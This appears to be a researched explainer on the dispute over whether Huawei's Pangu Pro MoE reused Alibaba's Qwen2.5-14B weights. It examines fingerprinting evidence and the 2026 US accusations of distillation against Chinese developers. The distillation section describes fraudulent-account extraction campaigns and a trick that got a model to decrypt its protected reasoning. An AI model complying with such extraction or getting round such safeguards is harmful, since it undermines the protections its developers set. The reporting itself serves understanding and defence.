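# The HonestAGI allegation against Huawei and trust in the origins of Chinese open-weight AI models

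## What did HonestAGI allege, and how did Huawei answer?

Pangu Pro MoE is a large language model that the Chinese technology company Huawei released for free download on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper alleges that Huawei built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from its competitor Alibaba, and presented the result as its own work. Huawei denied the allegation on 5 July. The model's origin mattered because Huawei was offering Pangu Pro MoE as proof that its own Ascend chips can train a competitive model without Nvidia hardware.

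### How a 14-billion-parameter model could become a 72-billion-parameter one

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Developers who train a model from scratch start with random weights, while those who use continued training start with weights from an earlier training run and train them further on more data. Continued training saves a lot of computing, and developers routinely do it openly.

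Anyone can do it to an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. Qwen2.5-14B and Pangu Pro MoE are both open-weight models. Huawei put Pangu Pro MoE's weights on the Chinese developer platform GitCode, together with basic code for running them, as The Decoder reported in *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*. Without that release, nobody outside Huawei could have compared the two models.

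They are not obviously alike. Qwen2.5-14B has about 14 billion weights and is "dense", which means that all of them take part in processing every token (the word or word fragment that a model handles as one unit). Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion weights and uses a mixture of experts, or MoE, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. In each layer a small router scores these sub-networks, the "experts", and picks some of them. The output is then the weighted sum

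$$y = \sum_i G(h)_i \, E_i(h)$$

where *h* is the model's internal representation of the token, *E<sub>i</sub>(h)* is what expert *i* computes from it, and *G(h)<sub>i</sub>* is the router's score for that expert, which is zero for every expert the router did not pick. Huawei's Pangu Team (2025), in the technical report *Pangu Pro MoE*, gives the model 64 such experts per layer. Eight of them work on any one token, alongside four shared experts, so about 16 billion of the 72 billion weights are active at a time.

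Huawei added a rule to this design for how the router chooses experts. An ordinary router may choose eight experts that sit on only a few chips, leaving the others idle. The Pangu Team simulated this for 64 experts spread over eight chips and found some imbalance almost certain when the model processes 16 tokens at once. Its "mixture of grouped experts" divides the experts into equal groups, typically one per chip, and uses exactly one expert from each group, so every chip does the same amount of work.

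A dense model can still become an MoE through upcycling, which means starting a larger model from a smaller trained model's weights and then training it further. Typically the developer keeps the attention matrices (the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another), copies the feed-forward block several times to make the experts, and adds a router. Yoon and colleagues cite Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba documented as upcycled from its dense Qwen-1.8B. The difference in size and design between Qwen2.5-14B and Pangu Pro MoE therefore does not rule out a shared origin.

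### The charges and the people making them

Yoon and colleagues' main allegation is that Huawei upcycled Qwen2.5-14B to make one of its Pangu models. Their evidence is a fingerprint, a measurable pattern in a model's weights that might identify which earlier model they came from. The two models' patterns had an average correlation of 0.927. The paper also accuses Huawei of violating copyright and fabricating parts of its technical report. According to Reuters, in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, the paper also accused Huawei of making false claims about how much it had invested in training the model.

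The evidence for these charges is very uneven. Yoon and colleagues support the upcycling charge with measurements that anyone can repeat. For the copyright charge, they call the use of Qwen "unauthorized" without going through the terms of its licence, although an open licence may allow this kind of reuse. The copyright charge over Qwen's weights fails if Huawei did not use them, and it still needs a legal argument if Huawei did.

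The charge of fabrication depends on what Huawei wrote. The *Pangu Pro MoE* report describes pre-training on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips, in three phases: 9.6 trillion tokens of general material, 3 trillion weighted towards reasoning, and 0.4 trillion of especially high-quality and difficult text. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning followed. The report ranks the finished model above Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemma3-27B, among others, on a wide range of benchmarks. Its training section names no earlier model as a starting point. Most readers would conclude that Huawei began with random weights, and if it began with Qwen, the section misled them by omission. HonestAGI's measurements don't test whether the token and chip figures are real.

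The paper's accusations are also less careful than its measurements. The abstract describes Pangu Pro MoE as "derived from" Qwen, while the introduction says only that it "may have been derived" from it. The paper later asserts that the model's core contributors "are probably aware of their misconduct", but gives no evidence of what any of them knew. It also gives the size of Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. The paper suggests that Huawei had a motive because a company cut off from advanced chips needs to show quickly what its own chips can do. This is plausible, but it isn't evidence that Huawei acted on that motive.

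Little is known about HonestAGI. The paper lists six authors: Do-hyeon Yoon, Minsoo Chun, Thomas Allen, Hans Müller, Min Wang and Rajesh Sharma. It gives their affiliation only as "Honest AGI Community", with an Outlook address, and declares no outside funding or competing interests. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025), on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, instead describes a single unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Reuters could neither contact HonestAGI nor learn who was behind it, and nobody is known to have confirmed any of the six identities. Because both sets of weights are public, readers can check the upcycling charge without trusting HonestAGI, but nobody can check the declaration of no competing interests.

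By 7 July the GitHub repository was gone. Inside Telecom reported in *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* that only a summary remained there. It is unclear who removed the rest or why. A copy survived on the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and the paper is still on the preprint server arXiv.

### Huawei's statement of 5 July

The reply came from Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research division, in a post on the Chinese messaging service WeChat. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei's AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) called it an "unusual step" for a secretive laboratory. (Dates vary a little in the press. Tech Edition's *Huawei defends AI model amid claims of using third-party code* (2025) puts both the paper and the denial a day later than Reuters does.)

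Reuters quotes the lab as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Incremental training is another name for continued training, so this is a direct denial of the central charge. The lab also pointed to its innovations in architecture, including the grouped experts. These do little to support its case, because upcycling a dense model also requires a new architecture, and a new routing rule can be used whether the weights were trained from scratch or taken from another model.

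*Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the lab also acknowledged that some basic components drew on "portions of open-source code from other open-source LLMs". The lab said it had followed the licences and marked the copyright in the source files, but did not say which models the code came from. It acknowledged reusing code, which defines a model's structure and runs it but contains nothing the model has learned. A developer can use Alibaba's Qwen code to train a new model from scratch, starting with random weights. The Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's files, which zhangxinyue reports as part of HonestAGI's evidence, is therefore as consistent with Huawei's account as with the accusation.

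The lab's denial leaves open whether it trained the model from scratch. Several outlets, including The Decoder in *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, paraphrased the lab as saying that it had, but the sentence Reuters quotes excludes only other manufacturers' models. That sentence would still be true if Huawei had expanded Pangu Pro MoE from an older model of its own. Neither Reuters nor Zhang mentions any training logs or early versions of the weights that might have backed up the denial.

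Alibaba, the alleged victim, did not immediately respond to Reuters, and on 7 July zhangxinyue wrote that the company had yet to comment.

### What Huawei had staked on the model

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI chips, which competes with Nvidia's. US export controls had restricted what Nvidia could sell to Chinese companies, and in the summer of 2025 The Decoder noted reports that DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up behind the widely used R1 model, had delayed its next model because it lacked Nvidia's H20 chips. The same article cites the chip analyst Dylan Patel's estimate that Huawei's upcoming Ascend 910C was less than a year behind the H20, while the previous generation had trailed by two years. A good model trained on Ascend chips would show buyers that thousands of them can work together reliably through months of training, which specifications alone cannot show. The *Pangu Pro MoE* report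 states that its studies show Ascend chips are capable of training the model at scale.

Huawei launched its first Pangu model in 2021, early by Chinese standards, but Reuters reported that observers had since come to see it as lagging behind rivals. Huawei also hoped to win over developers by releasing model weights for free.

If the model began as Qwen, part of its ability came from Alibaba's training run, and its benchmark scores no longer show what Huawei's data and chips can achieve on their own. Part of the hardware claim would survive, because continued training on 13 trillion tokens with 4,000 Ascend chips would still be a very large job. But Huawei would lose the stronger claim that a Chinese company can make a competitive model from scratch on Chinese hardware.

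Reuters reported that the statement called the model the first large-scale one built entirely on Ascend chips, while Bloomberg Law reported the claim as the first model "of its kind" trained on them. Bloomberg Law's narrower version is more likely, because Huawei's technical report refers to an earlier and larger Ascend model, Pangu Ultra MoE, and reuses its training techniques.

### The insider account

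On 6 July an anonymous author published *盘古之殇* (2025), roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu", a long Chinese text in a GitHub repository named "True Story of Pangu". The author claims to work on the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab and, to prove it, gives details of managers, team names and working Saturdays in Suzhou. The testimony, including the allegations below, is unverified.

According to this account, the trouble began well before Pangu Pro MoE. Huawei's older 135-billion-parameter model performed badly, partly because its tokenizer inefficiently used a whole token for every character. A separate group, Wang Yunhe's small-model laboratory, then produced a replacement known internally as 135B V2. The group said it had adapted the old model's weights and gained about ten points on average with only a few hundred billion tokens of further training. Colleagues who examined the replacement concluded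 that it was Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B with added layers and wider feed-forward blocks. It had 82 layers instead of the old model's 107, the distributions of many of its parameters were almost identical to Qwen's, and its code still used "Qwen" as a class name. Huawei nevertheless supplied the model to other business units and to outside customers.

The author says that the same group later made Pangu Pro MoE by continued training of Qwen2.5-14B, but told others in the company that the model was an expansion of its own 7-billion-parameter model. The author remarks that even this account would contradict the technical report. It would not contradict the sentence from the denial that Reuters quotes. Colleagues told the author that the group had tried to remove the traces of Qwen, even by training on deliberately dirty data, and had used so much computing power on this that it could have trained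 a model of the same class from scratch. The author also alleges that the group built a 718-billion-parameter model on the weights of DeepSeek-V3 while other colleagues were honestly training one of the same size.

The account also defends one of Huawei's models. The author vouches, "with life and honour", for a later 135-billion-parameter model, 135B V3, which Huawei published as Pangu Ultra, and says that the team trained it from scratch on Ascend chips without any sudden jumps in its error. If that is right, Huawei already had proof, from a model other than the disputed one, that a large model could be trained from scratch on Ascend chips.

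The author admits that part of this account is hearsay from colleagues, and offers no internal records, for fear that Huawei's information security staff would trace them. The author also has an obvious grudge, and complains at length that the small-model laboratory took the team's data, code and credit. The account was written two days after HonestAGI's paper and discusses it, so their agreement about Qwen2.5-14B is not independent confirmation. That objection does not apply to the story of 135B V2, a model HonestAGI's paper does not cover. In the author's favor, the account is specific enough for hundreds of Huawei employees to contradict, and it incriminates the author, who admits to having signed some of the technical reports. The author also concedes that HonestAGI's analysis may not have been strong enough.

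Huawei declined to comment on the account, according to Tech Edition and Inside Telecom, which draws on the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*. The controversy came back in March 2026, when Wang Yunhe, by then director of Noah's Ark Lab and head of Pangu, left Huawei after nearly nine years to found a start-up. In *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy*, DIGITIMES repeated Huawei's July 2025 denial and had no new statement from the company. It did not attribute Wang's departure to the allegations. In June 2026, DIGITIMES reported in *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* that Huawei was trying to restore Pangu's profile as competition among China's large models grew tougher.

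## Do the published weights show that Huawei's model came from Alibaba's?

The published weights very probably show that Huawei's model came from Alibaba's. The best evidence is a match that chance cannot explain, found with a method that compares the two models' weights much more directly than HonestAGI's fingerprint does. However, only one paper reports this match, and the paper's latest version leaves it out. HonestAGI's fingerprint is weaker evidence because it reduces each model to a few short curves, and unrelated models can have similar curves.

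### HonestAGI's fingerprint

Later papers call HonestAGI's method PDF, short for Parameter Distribution Fingerprint. It uses the four attention matrices in each layer, known as query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). Q and K determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, V determines what it takes from them, and O passes the result on to the rest of the model. Each matrix holds millions of weights. PDF keeps one number from each, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights spread around their average:

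$$\sigma_l^M = \mathrm{std}(M_l)$$

Here *l* is the layer and *M* is Q, K, V or O. This leaves four sequences per model, with one number per layer. Yoon and colleagues normalise each sequence to an average of zero and a variance of one. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its sequence by interpolation. They then compute the Pearson correlation between the two models' sequences, which is 1 if the curves have exactly the same shape and 0 if they have no linear relation. (The normalisation makes the curves easier to plot together, but it cannot change the score, because Pearson correlation ignores average and scale anyway.)

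The correlations between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, averaging 0.927. When Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models with one another, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

They also tried the method on models whose ancestry is public. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of a Meta model, had almost the same curves as its parent, and so did two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The curves also stayed similar when Alibaba upcycled Qwen-1.8B into an MoE. These cases show that derived models tend to keep their parents' curves. The accusation against Huawei depends on the converse, that models with similar curves are nearly always related, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

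### Why 0.927 proves less than it seems to

Twelve models make only 66 pairs, and Yoon and colleagues give no false-positive rate. Even if none of 66 unrelated pairs had matched Pangu's score, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 4.5%. Some of their own pairs came close to that score, with correlations within the Qwen family ranging from 0.4 to 0.9. They attribute this range to natural variation among models that share infrastructure and methods. If shared methods can produce 0.9, a company that trained from scratch but followed Alibaba's methods closely might also score high.

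Each curve also has only dozens of points, one per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so there are far fewer independent data points than layers. A standard significance test on a Pearson correlation treats every layer as a separate observation, so it exaggerates the evidence. Two curves that both rise towards the last layers will correlate strongly whatever else differs between the models.

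In the notes accompanying its *LLM Fingerprint* code, HonestAGI conceded that some models overlap by coincidence in V and O, where Pangu scored highest. But it argued that Pangu also matched Qwen in its feed-forward blocks, attention biases and normalisation weights, and that this was too much for coincidence. The argument is fair, but a single training recipe shapes all of these, so the matches are not independent.

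The obvious way to check PDF is to run it on many models known to be unrelated. Chen, Shang and Liu did this in *Who Built This Model?* (August 2026), using 27 pairs from different developers. They also tested ten pairs from the same series but of different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 20 pairs that shared a base model and differed only in fine-tuning.

| Relation between the two models | PDF scores | Pairs above 0.927 |
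|---|---|---|
| Different developers, no shared weights | 0.482 to 0.956 | 5 of 27 |
| Same series, different sizes | 0.566 to 0.986 | 4 of 10 |
| Same base model, different fine-tuning | 0.997 to 1.000 | 20 of 20 |

Taken at face value, these results weaken HonestAGI's case. Nearly one in five unrelated pairs scored higher than Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. Meta's Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-LLM-7B had the highest score, 0.956. Fifteen of the 27 pairs scored above 0.7, the top of the range that HonestAGI presented as normal.

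The two papers may not use the same scale, though. Chen and colleagues describe the scores in their plots as normalised to between 0 and 1, but give no formula. If they rescaled correlations from between −1 and 1 to between 0 and 1, HonestAGI's 0.927 would become 0.964, and no unrelated pair would reach it. Their example cut-off of 0.92 would then correspond to a correlation of only 0.84. Their tables contain negative scores for another fingerprinting method, which suggests that the numbers there are raw correlations and can be compared directly with HonestAGI's. However, undoing the supposed rescaling would give the median unrelated pair a correlation of about 0.55, in the middle of HonestAGI's normal range, which supports the idea that the scores were rescaled.

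Chen and colleagues' main criticism of PDF is that its scores for unrelated pairs of models overlap heavily with its scores for same-series pairs. The AUC, the probability that a random same-series pair outscores a random unrelated pair, was 0.655, where guessing would give 0.5. This matters less in this case because two sizes of one series often start from separate random weights, so a test of lineage has no particular reason to distinguish them from unrelated models. PDF separated same-series pairs from pairs with a common base model with an AUC of 1.000, the maximum.

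PDF has also done well on LeaFBench, a benchmark for identifying which models derive from which. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.996 for PDF, compared with 0.812 to 0.992 for three other published methods. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, PDF caught 99.2% of related ones. So some cut-off separates the two groups well, but these figures don't show that Pangu's score of 0.927 falls on the related side of it. In Chen and colleagues' data, a cut-off that perfectly separated pairs with a common base from other pairs would have to lie between 0.986 and 0.997, which would put Pangu below it. That doesn't clear Huawei, because the pairs with a common base differ only by fine-tuning, and trillions of tokens of further training could well lower a derived model's score.

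Results from Trace, Chen and colleagues' own measure, hint that HonestAGI's data may be stronger for the feed-forward matrices. For each matrix, Trace takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When the weights average close to zero, this is the standard deviation times a constant, so Trace nearly matches PDF, except that it also includes the three feed-forward matrices in each layer. Yet unrelated pairs scored only 0.03 to 0.62 on Trace. If the feed-forward matrices explain the difference, then the similarity that Yoon and colleagues found between Pangu's feed-forward curves and Qwen's deserves more weight than the famous 0.927 figure. Unfortunately, they presented those curves only as plots, with a single pair of Alibaba models for contrast.

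Other weight fingerprints have a better record on false positives. In *AWM*, Zeng (2026) reports a method that compares weight matrices directly and classified all 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs correctly. When Chen and colleagues ran AWM on their own pairs, every unrelated pair scored below 0.01 and every pair with a common base model scored above 0.99. The true false-positive rate could still be about 3% given no errors in Zeng's 90 unrelated pairs, but the wide gap between the scores in Chen and colleagues' test is reassuring.

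### Matching the two models channel by channel

Zhang, of Tsinghua University, and Goldstein, of the research group EleutherAI, test for weight homology, which means that two models' weights descend from the same starting weights. Their method, MDIR, begins with the embedding table, which has one row for each token and *n* columns, or channels. A token's row is the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model.

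In a model trained from scratch, the random starting weights decide which channel ends up carrying what. Two companies that train separately may both place "take" close to "took", but channel 17 in one model has no reason to correspond to any single channel in the other. If one model descends from the other, the channels should still pair off one to one. MDIR checks for this in four steps:

1. Find the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and keep only their rows. Call the two resulting tables *E* and *E′*.
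2. Compute the rotation *U* that brings one table as close as possible to the other, by minimising ‖*E′* − *EU*ᵀ‖².
3. Find the simple reordering of channels, *P*, that comes closest to *U*. The closeness is the trace *c* = Tr(*PU*ᵀ), which reaches its maximum of *n* if the rotation only reorders channels.
4. Work out how likely a trace this large would be if the rotation were random.

For one fixed reordering, the probability that a random rotation reaches a large trace *c* is roughly *e*<sup>−c²/2</sup>. Because step 3 picks the best of *n*! possible reorderings, the estimate has to allow for all of them:

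$$p \lesssim n!\; e^{-c^2/2}$$

The first version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper, from August 2025, applied MDIR to Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B. The two vocabularies share 101,486 tokens, about two-thirds of each. The trace was 3862 and the p-value was 10<sup>−3,222,373</sup>. The attention matrices and the feed-forward blocks, including Pangu's shared experts, gave similarly tiny p-values. Zhang and Goldstein concluded that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B, and that this raises concerns about the reliability of Huawei's technical report.

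The headline number is easy to check. With *n* = 5120 channels, the formula gives

$$\ln p \approx \ln(5120!) - \frac{3862^2}{2} \approx 38{,}615 - 7{,}457{,}522 = -7{,}418{,}907$$

which is about 10<sup>−3,221,990</sup>. The small difference from the published figure is what one would expect if the true trace was 3862.2 and the paper rounded it.

The trace is easier to interpret than a probability with three million zeros. Under the formula, a trace below about 278 is no evidence, because the best of so many reorderings could reach it by luck. Pangu's is nearly fourteen times that, and 75% of the maximum. Traces calculated from other p-values in the August version are almost 100% of the maximum for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned variant, and about 71% for Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which the paper lists as a case of heavy continued training. By this measure, Pangu Pro MoE is about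 as close to Qwen2.5-14B as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B is to its predecessor, Qwen2-7B.

The channels did not line up in their original order. The matches in Pangu appear as isolated dots on a nearly blank plot, whereas Alibaba's documented upcycling of Qwen-1.8B produced a clean diagonal. The August version classifies Pangu as plagiarism "with comprehensive obfuscation". Ordinary training does not shuffle channels, so if the plots are right, someone probably reordered Pangu's, but the plots cannot show who did it or why.

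### How far to trust the match

A p-value this small depends on the assumption that the weights of unrelated models differ by a completely random rotation. This holds exactly for random starting weights, but Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that AdamW, the usual training algorithm, is harder to analyse because it adjusts each weight separately. Tests on real models are therefore stronger evidence than the theory.

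One such control compared DeepSeek-V3 with Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that has a similar architecture but a separate origin. MDIR found no significant match between them, or between Llama-3.1-8B and either Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-8B. REEF, a rival method that compares models' internal activity instead of their weights, gave similarity scores above 0.8 for some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The August version suggests that models trained on tens of trillions of tokens come to represent text in similar ways, which would produce false matches with REEF but not with MDIR.

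A smaller experiment separated the effects of training data and starting weights. It used four models of 291 million parameters, made from two random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights) and two datasets, one of general web text and one of mathematics. MDIR matched models that shared a seed, even though their data differed, but not models that shared only a dataset. So if Huawei had merely trained on much the same text as Alibaba, MDIR should have found no match.

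The published p-value is certainly too small, and the August version says so. Computers store weights with limited precision, and the calculation in step 2 becomes unstable for some matrices. Repeating it at a higher precision changed the result by about 1%. The paper estimates that, in a very unlucky case, the true trace could be half the measured one. Even then, the trace would be 1931 instead of 3862, and the formula would give a p-value of about 10<sup>−793,000</sup>. Numerical error therefore cannot make coincidence a plausible explanation for the match. If the result is wrong, the cause is much more likely to be a bug or a mix-up of model files, the chance of which no p-value measures. The controls make a bug in the method less likely, but they would not reveal a mistake in handling Pangu's files.

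If the match is real, most innocent explanations fail. Reusing open-source code, which Huawei acknowledged, could not make thousands of channels line up. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, copies behaviour but leaves the weights unrelated. If Pangu Pro MoE was built from an older Huawei model, that model would have to share weights with Qwen. Two models that start from the same random seed also count as homologous under MDIR's definition, but it is hard to see how Huawei and Alibaba could have started from the same weights by accident.

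MDIR cannot show which model was derived from the other, because the calculation is the same in both directions. The August version based the direction on release dates, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B about nine months before Pangu Pro MoE came out. The match also doesn't show whether Huawei started from Alibaba's original release or from someone's fine-tuned copy of it.

The revision of early 2026 drops the Pangu case study and lists the model under "Models of unclear origin". Whatever the reason, the strongest published evidence against Huawei now appears only in a superseded version of the paper. That is a good reason to want an independent replication, but it does not invalidate the original calculation, because the revision keeps the same formula for the p-value and still presents DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as an unrelated pair. It also reports that MDIR classified every pair in LeaFBench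 correctly. MDIR runs on a single PC, even without a graphics card, so anyone with copies of Huawei's and Alibaba's models can repeat the test.

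## What does the case say about independent development at Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek?

The case is evidence only against Huawei's claim that it built Pangu Pro MoE without another manufacturer's weights. It is not evidence that Alibaba or DeepSeek copied anyone's weights, and it has no bearing on whether any of the three companies trained its models on a rival's outputs.

"Independently developed" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence:

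| Claim | Evidence that could test it | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are the developer's own | Comparison with earlier models; training logs and early versions of the weights | Comparison: yes, if both models are open-weight. Logs: only if the developer releases them |
| The developer did not distil a rival's model | The training data; the rival's usage logs | Rarely, because the two companies hold them |
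| The code and architecture are its own | Code, configuration files and copyright notices | Only what the developer releases |
| The hardware is its own, or at least domestic | Purchase records and training logs; sometimes traces in the weights | Records: rarely. Traces: yes, for some open-weight models |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Kimi K2's architecture is similar to DeepSeek-V3's, for example, but MDIR detected no sign of shared weights. A developer could also start from random weights on its own chips and still take much of its fine-tuning data from a rival's model.

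Weights are the part of a model that outsiders can check most easily, but a match is more informative than the lack of one. A comparison can reveal only a published parent model, so a model that matches nothing may still descend from an unreleased one. The Pangu affair involved little disagreement about code because Huawei acknowledged reusing open-source components.

### Huawei's weights and Huawei's chips

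The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE is about where its starting weights came from. A developer can load weights onto any chip with suitable software, so even if these came from Qwen2.5-14B, Huawei's claim that it trained the model on Ascend chips could still be true.

If Huawei reused Alibaba's weights, its model is weaker evidence that Ascend chips can train a model from scratch, because the benchmark scores reflect both companies' training. Someone would have to repeat the run from random weights, with the same data and chips, to measure what Huawei's training achieves alone.

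### Alibaba's model as the alleged source

Alibaba's model is the alleged source, so the affair gives no reason to doubt that Alibaba trained Qwen itself, but it didn't test Qwen's originality either. MDIR's match is symmetrical and would, in principle, also appear if both models descended from a third, though nothing in the affair suggests that they did.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) provides a little positive evidence of independent development at Alibaba. It compares Qwen2.5-7B with ten independently trained models, including Meta's Llama2-7B, and finds it very different from all of them. However, most of the ten are old or small models that Alibaba would have had little reason to copy.

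### DeepSeek's declared reuse

DeepSeek has openly built models on Alibaba's weights. For example, it made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on outputs from its own R1 model, and it included both R1 and Qwen in the name.

SELF's measurements agree with the name. For each of a model's first eight layers, the method multiplies the query and key matrices in two ways:

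$$X_\sigma = W_Q W_K^{T}, \qquad X_\lambda = W_Q^{T} W_K$$

SELF keeps the 256 largest singular values of the first product and the 256 largest eigenvalues of the second. These numbers describe how strongly each product scales space along its main directions. SELF scales each list to unit length, then adds up the absolute differences between two models' lists. A developer can't hide a model's origin from SELF by reordering its channels. Reordering them with a permutation *P* turns the first product into *PX<sub>σ</sub>P*<sup>T</sup>, which has the same singular values, and leaves the second product unchanged.

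The distance between DeepSeek's 7B model and its declared base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was 3.37. The 1.5B version was 4.78 from its Qwen base, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was 4.79 from Llama-3.1-8B. Unrelated models were all more than 34 apart, and Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off at 24. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is closer to DeepSeek's 7B model than to Alibaba's general model Qwen2.5-7B, which is 13.21 away.

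SELF might be less decisive on Pangu Pro MoE, because heavy further training removes much of the margin for identifying a descendant. Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-Coder-7B certainly descends from Qwen2.5-7B, yet the distance between them was already 20.98.

DeepSeek disclosed the reuse in its small models, whereas Huawei's technical report did not warn readers of the alleged reuse. Readers can see from the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that part of the model's ability came from Alibaba, so they won't take its scores as evidence of what DeepSeek can train from scratch. The small models also provide no evidence about the origin of DeepSeek's large models, V3 and R1, which DeepSeek presents as its own.

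### The distillation dispute of 2026

Distillation alone does not leave a match that MDIR or SELF could detect, so most of the evidence is in the logs of the company whose model produced the outputs. In 2026, US companies and agencies used such evidence to accuse several Chinese developers of distillation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its model Claude. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic says it identified the companies through internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. It says it also traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. The post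 does not include the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

Even complete logs would show only that a company collected outputs, not how it used them. The evidence is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and found that the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges. That is tiny for a training set, but Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, where small amounts of good feedback can be valuable. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models.

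In April, White House science policy director Michael Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). By July, the administration still backed open-weight models in general but was accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

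The broadest accusation is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, but not Huawei. It alleges that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from US models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. It accuses Alibaba of distilling several Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025, about a year after Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B, so the charge does not concern the model in the Pangu affair.

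The advisory's dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in early 2025, and two of the twelve models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used those two only for later versions of its models, and only after the stated period.

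The claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy also looks too strong. Huawei reports pre-training Pangu Pro MoE on 13 trillion tokens, and ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. High-quality outputs from another model can have a large effect for their volume, particularly on reasoning and coding, but they don't replace the rest of the training.

OpenAI made its accusation on 30 September. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that users normally don't see. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt and transcribe it in another. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals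 working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution, citing security reasons.

Most of this campaign came too late to help train Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. OpenAI saw only low-level activity from 1 July, then 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down, it had seen 15,000 suspicious users. Moonshot could have used other sources, however, and the advisory alleges that it trained K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in July that many people doubted distillation could account for K3's abilities.

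China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations in July, saying that they "lack any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). It also argued that Chinese models have come out too soon after their US counterparts for distillation to explain them. This argument is weak if Anthropic is right about how quickly MiniMax switched to a new Claude model.

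The ministry also countered that many US companies have distilled Chinese models, but it named no company and gave no evidence. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, Chen and Li (2026) reported that after the September advisory the ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures. They also complained that the advisory provided no evidence. That criticism is fair for the advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot, which list models and skills but no account records or sample prompts.

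Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other but describe similar behaviour, so Chinese developers probably collected US models' outputs on a large scale. The US agencies may be relying on the same companies' logs, so their advisory isn't clearly independent evidence. How much the outputs contributed to any particular model is unknown.

### Traces of Nvidia chips in the weights

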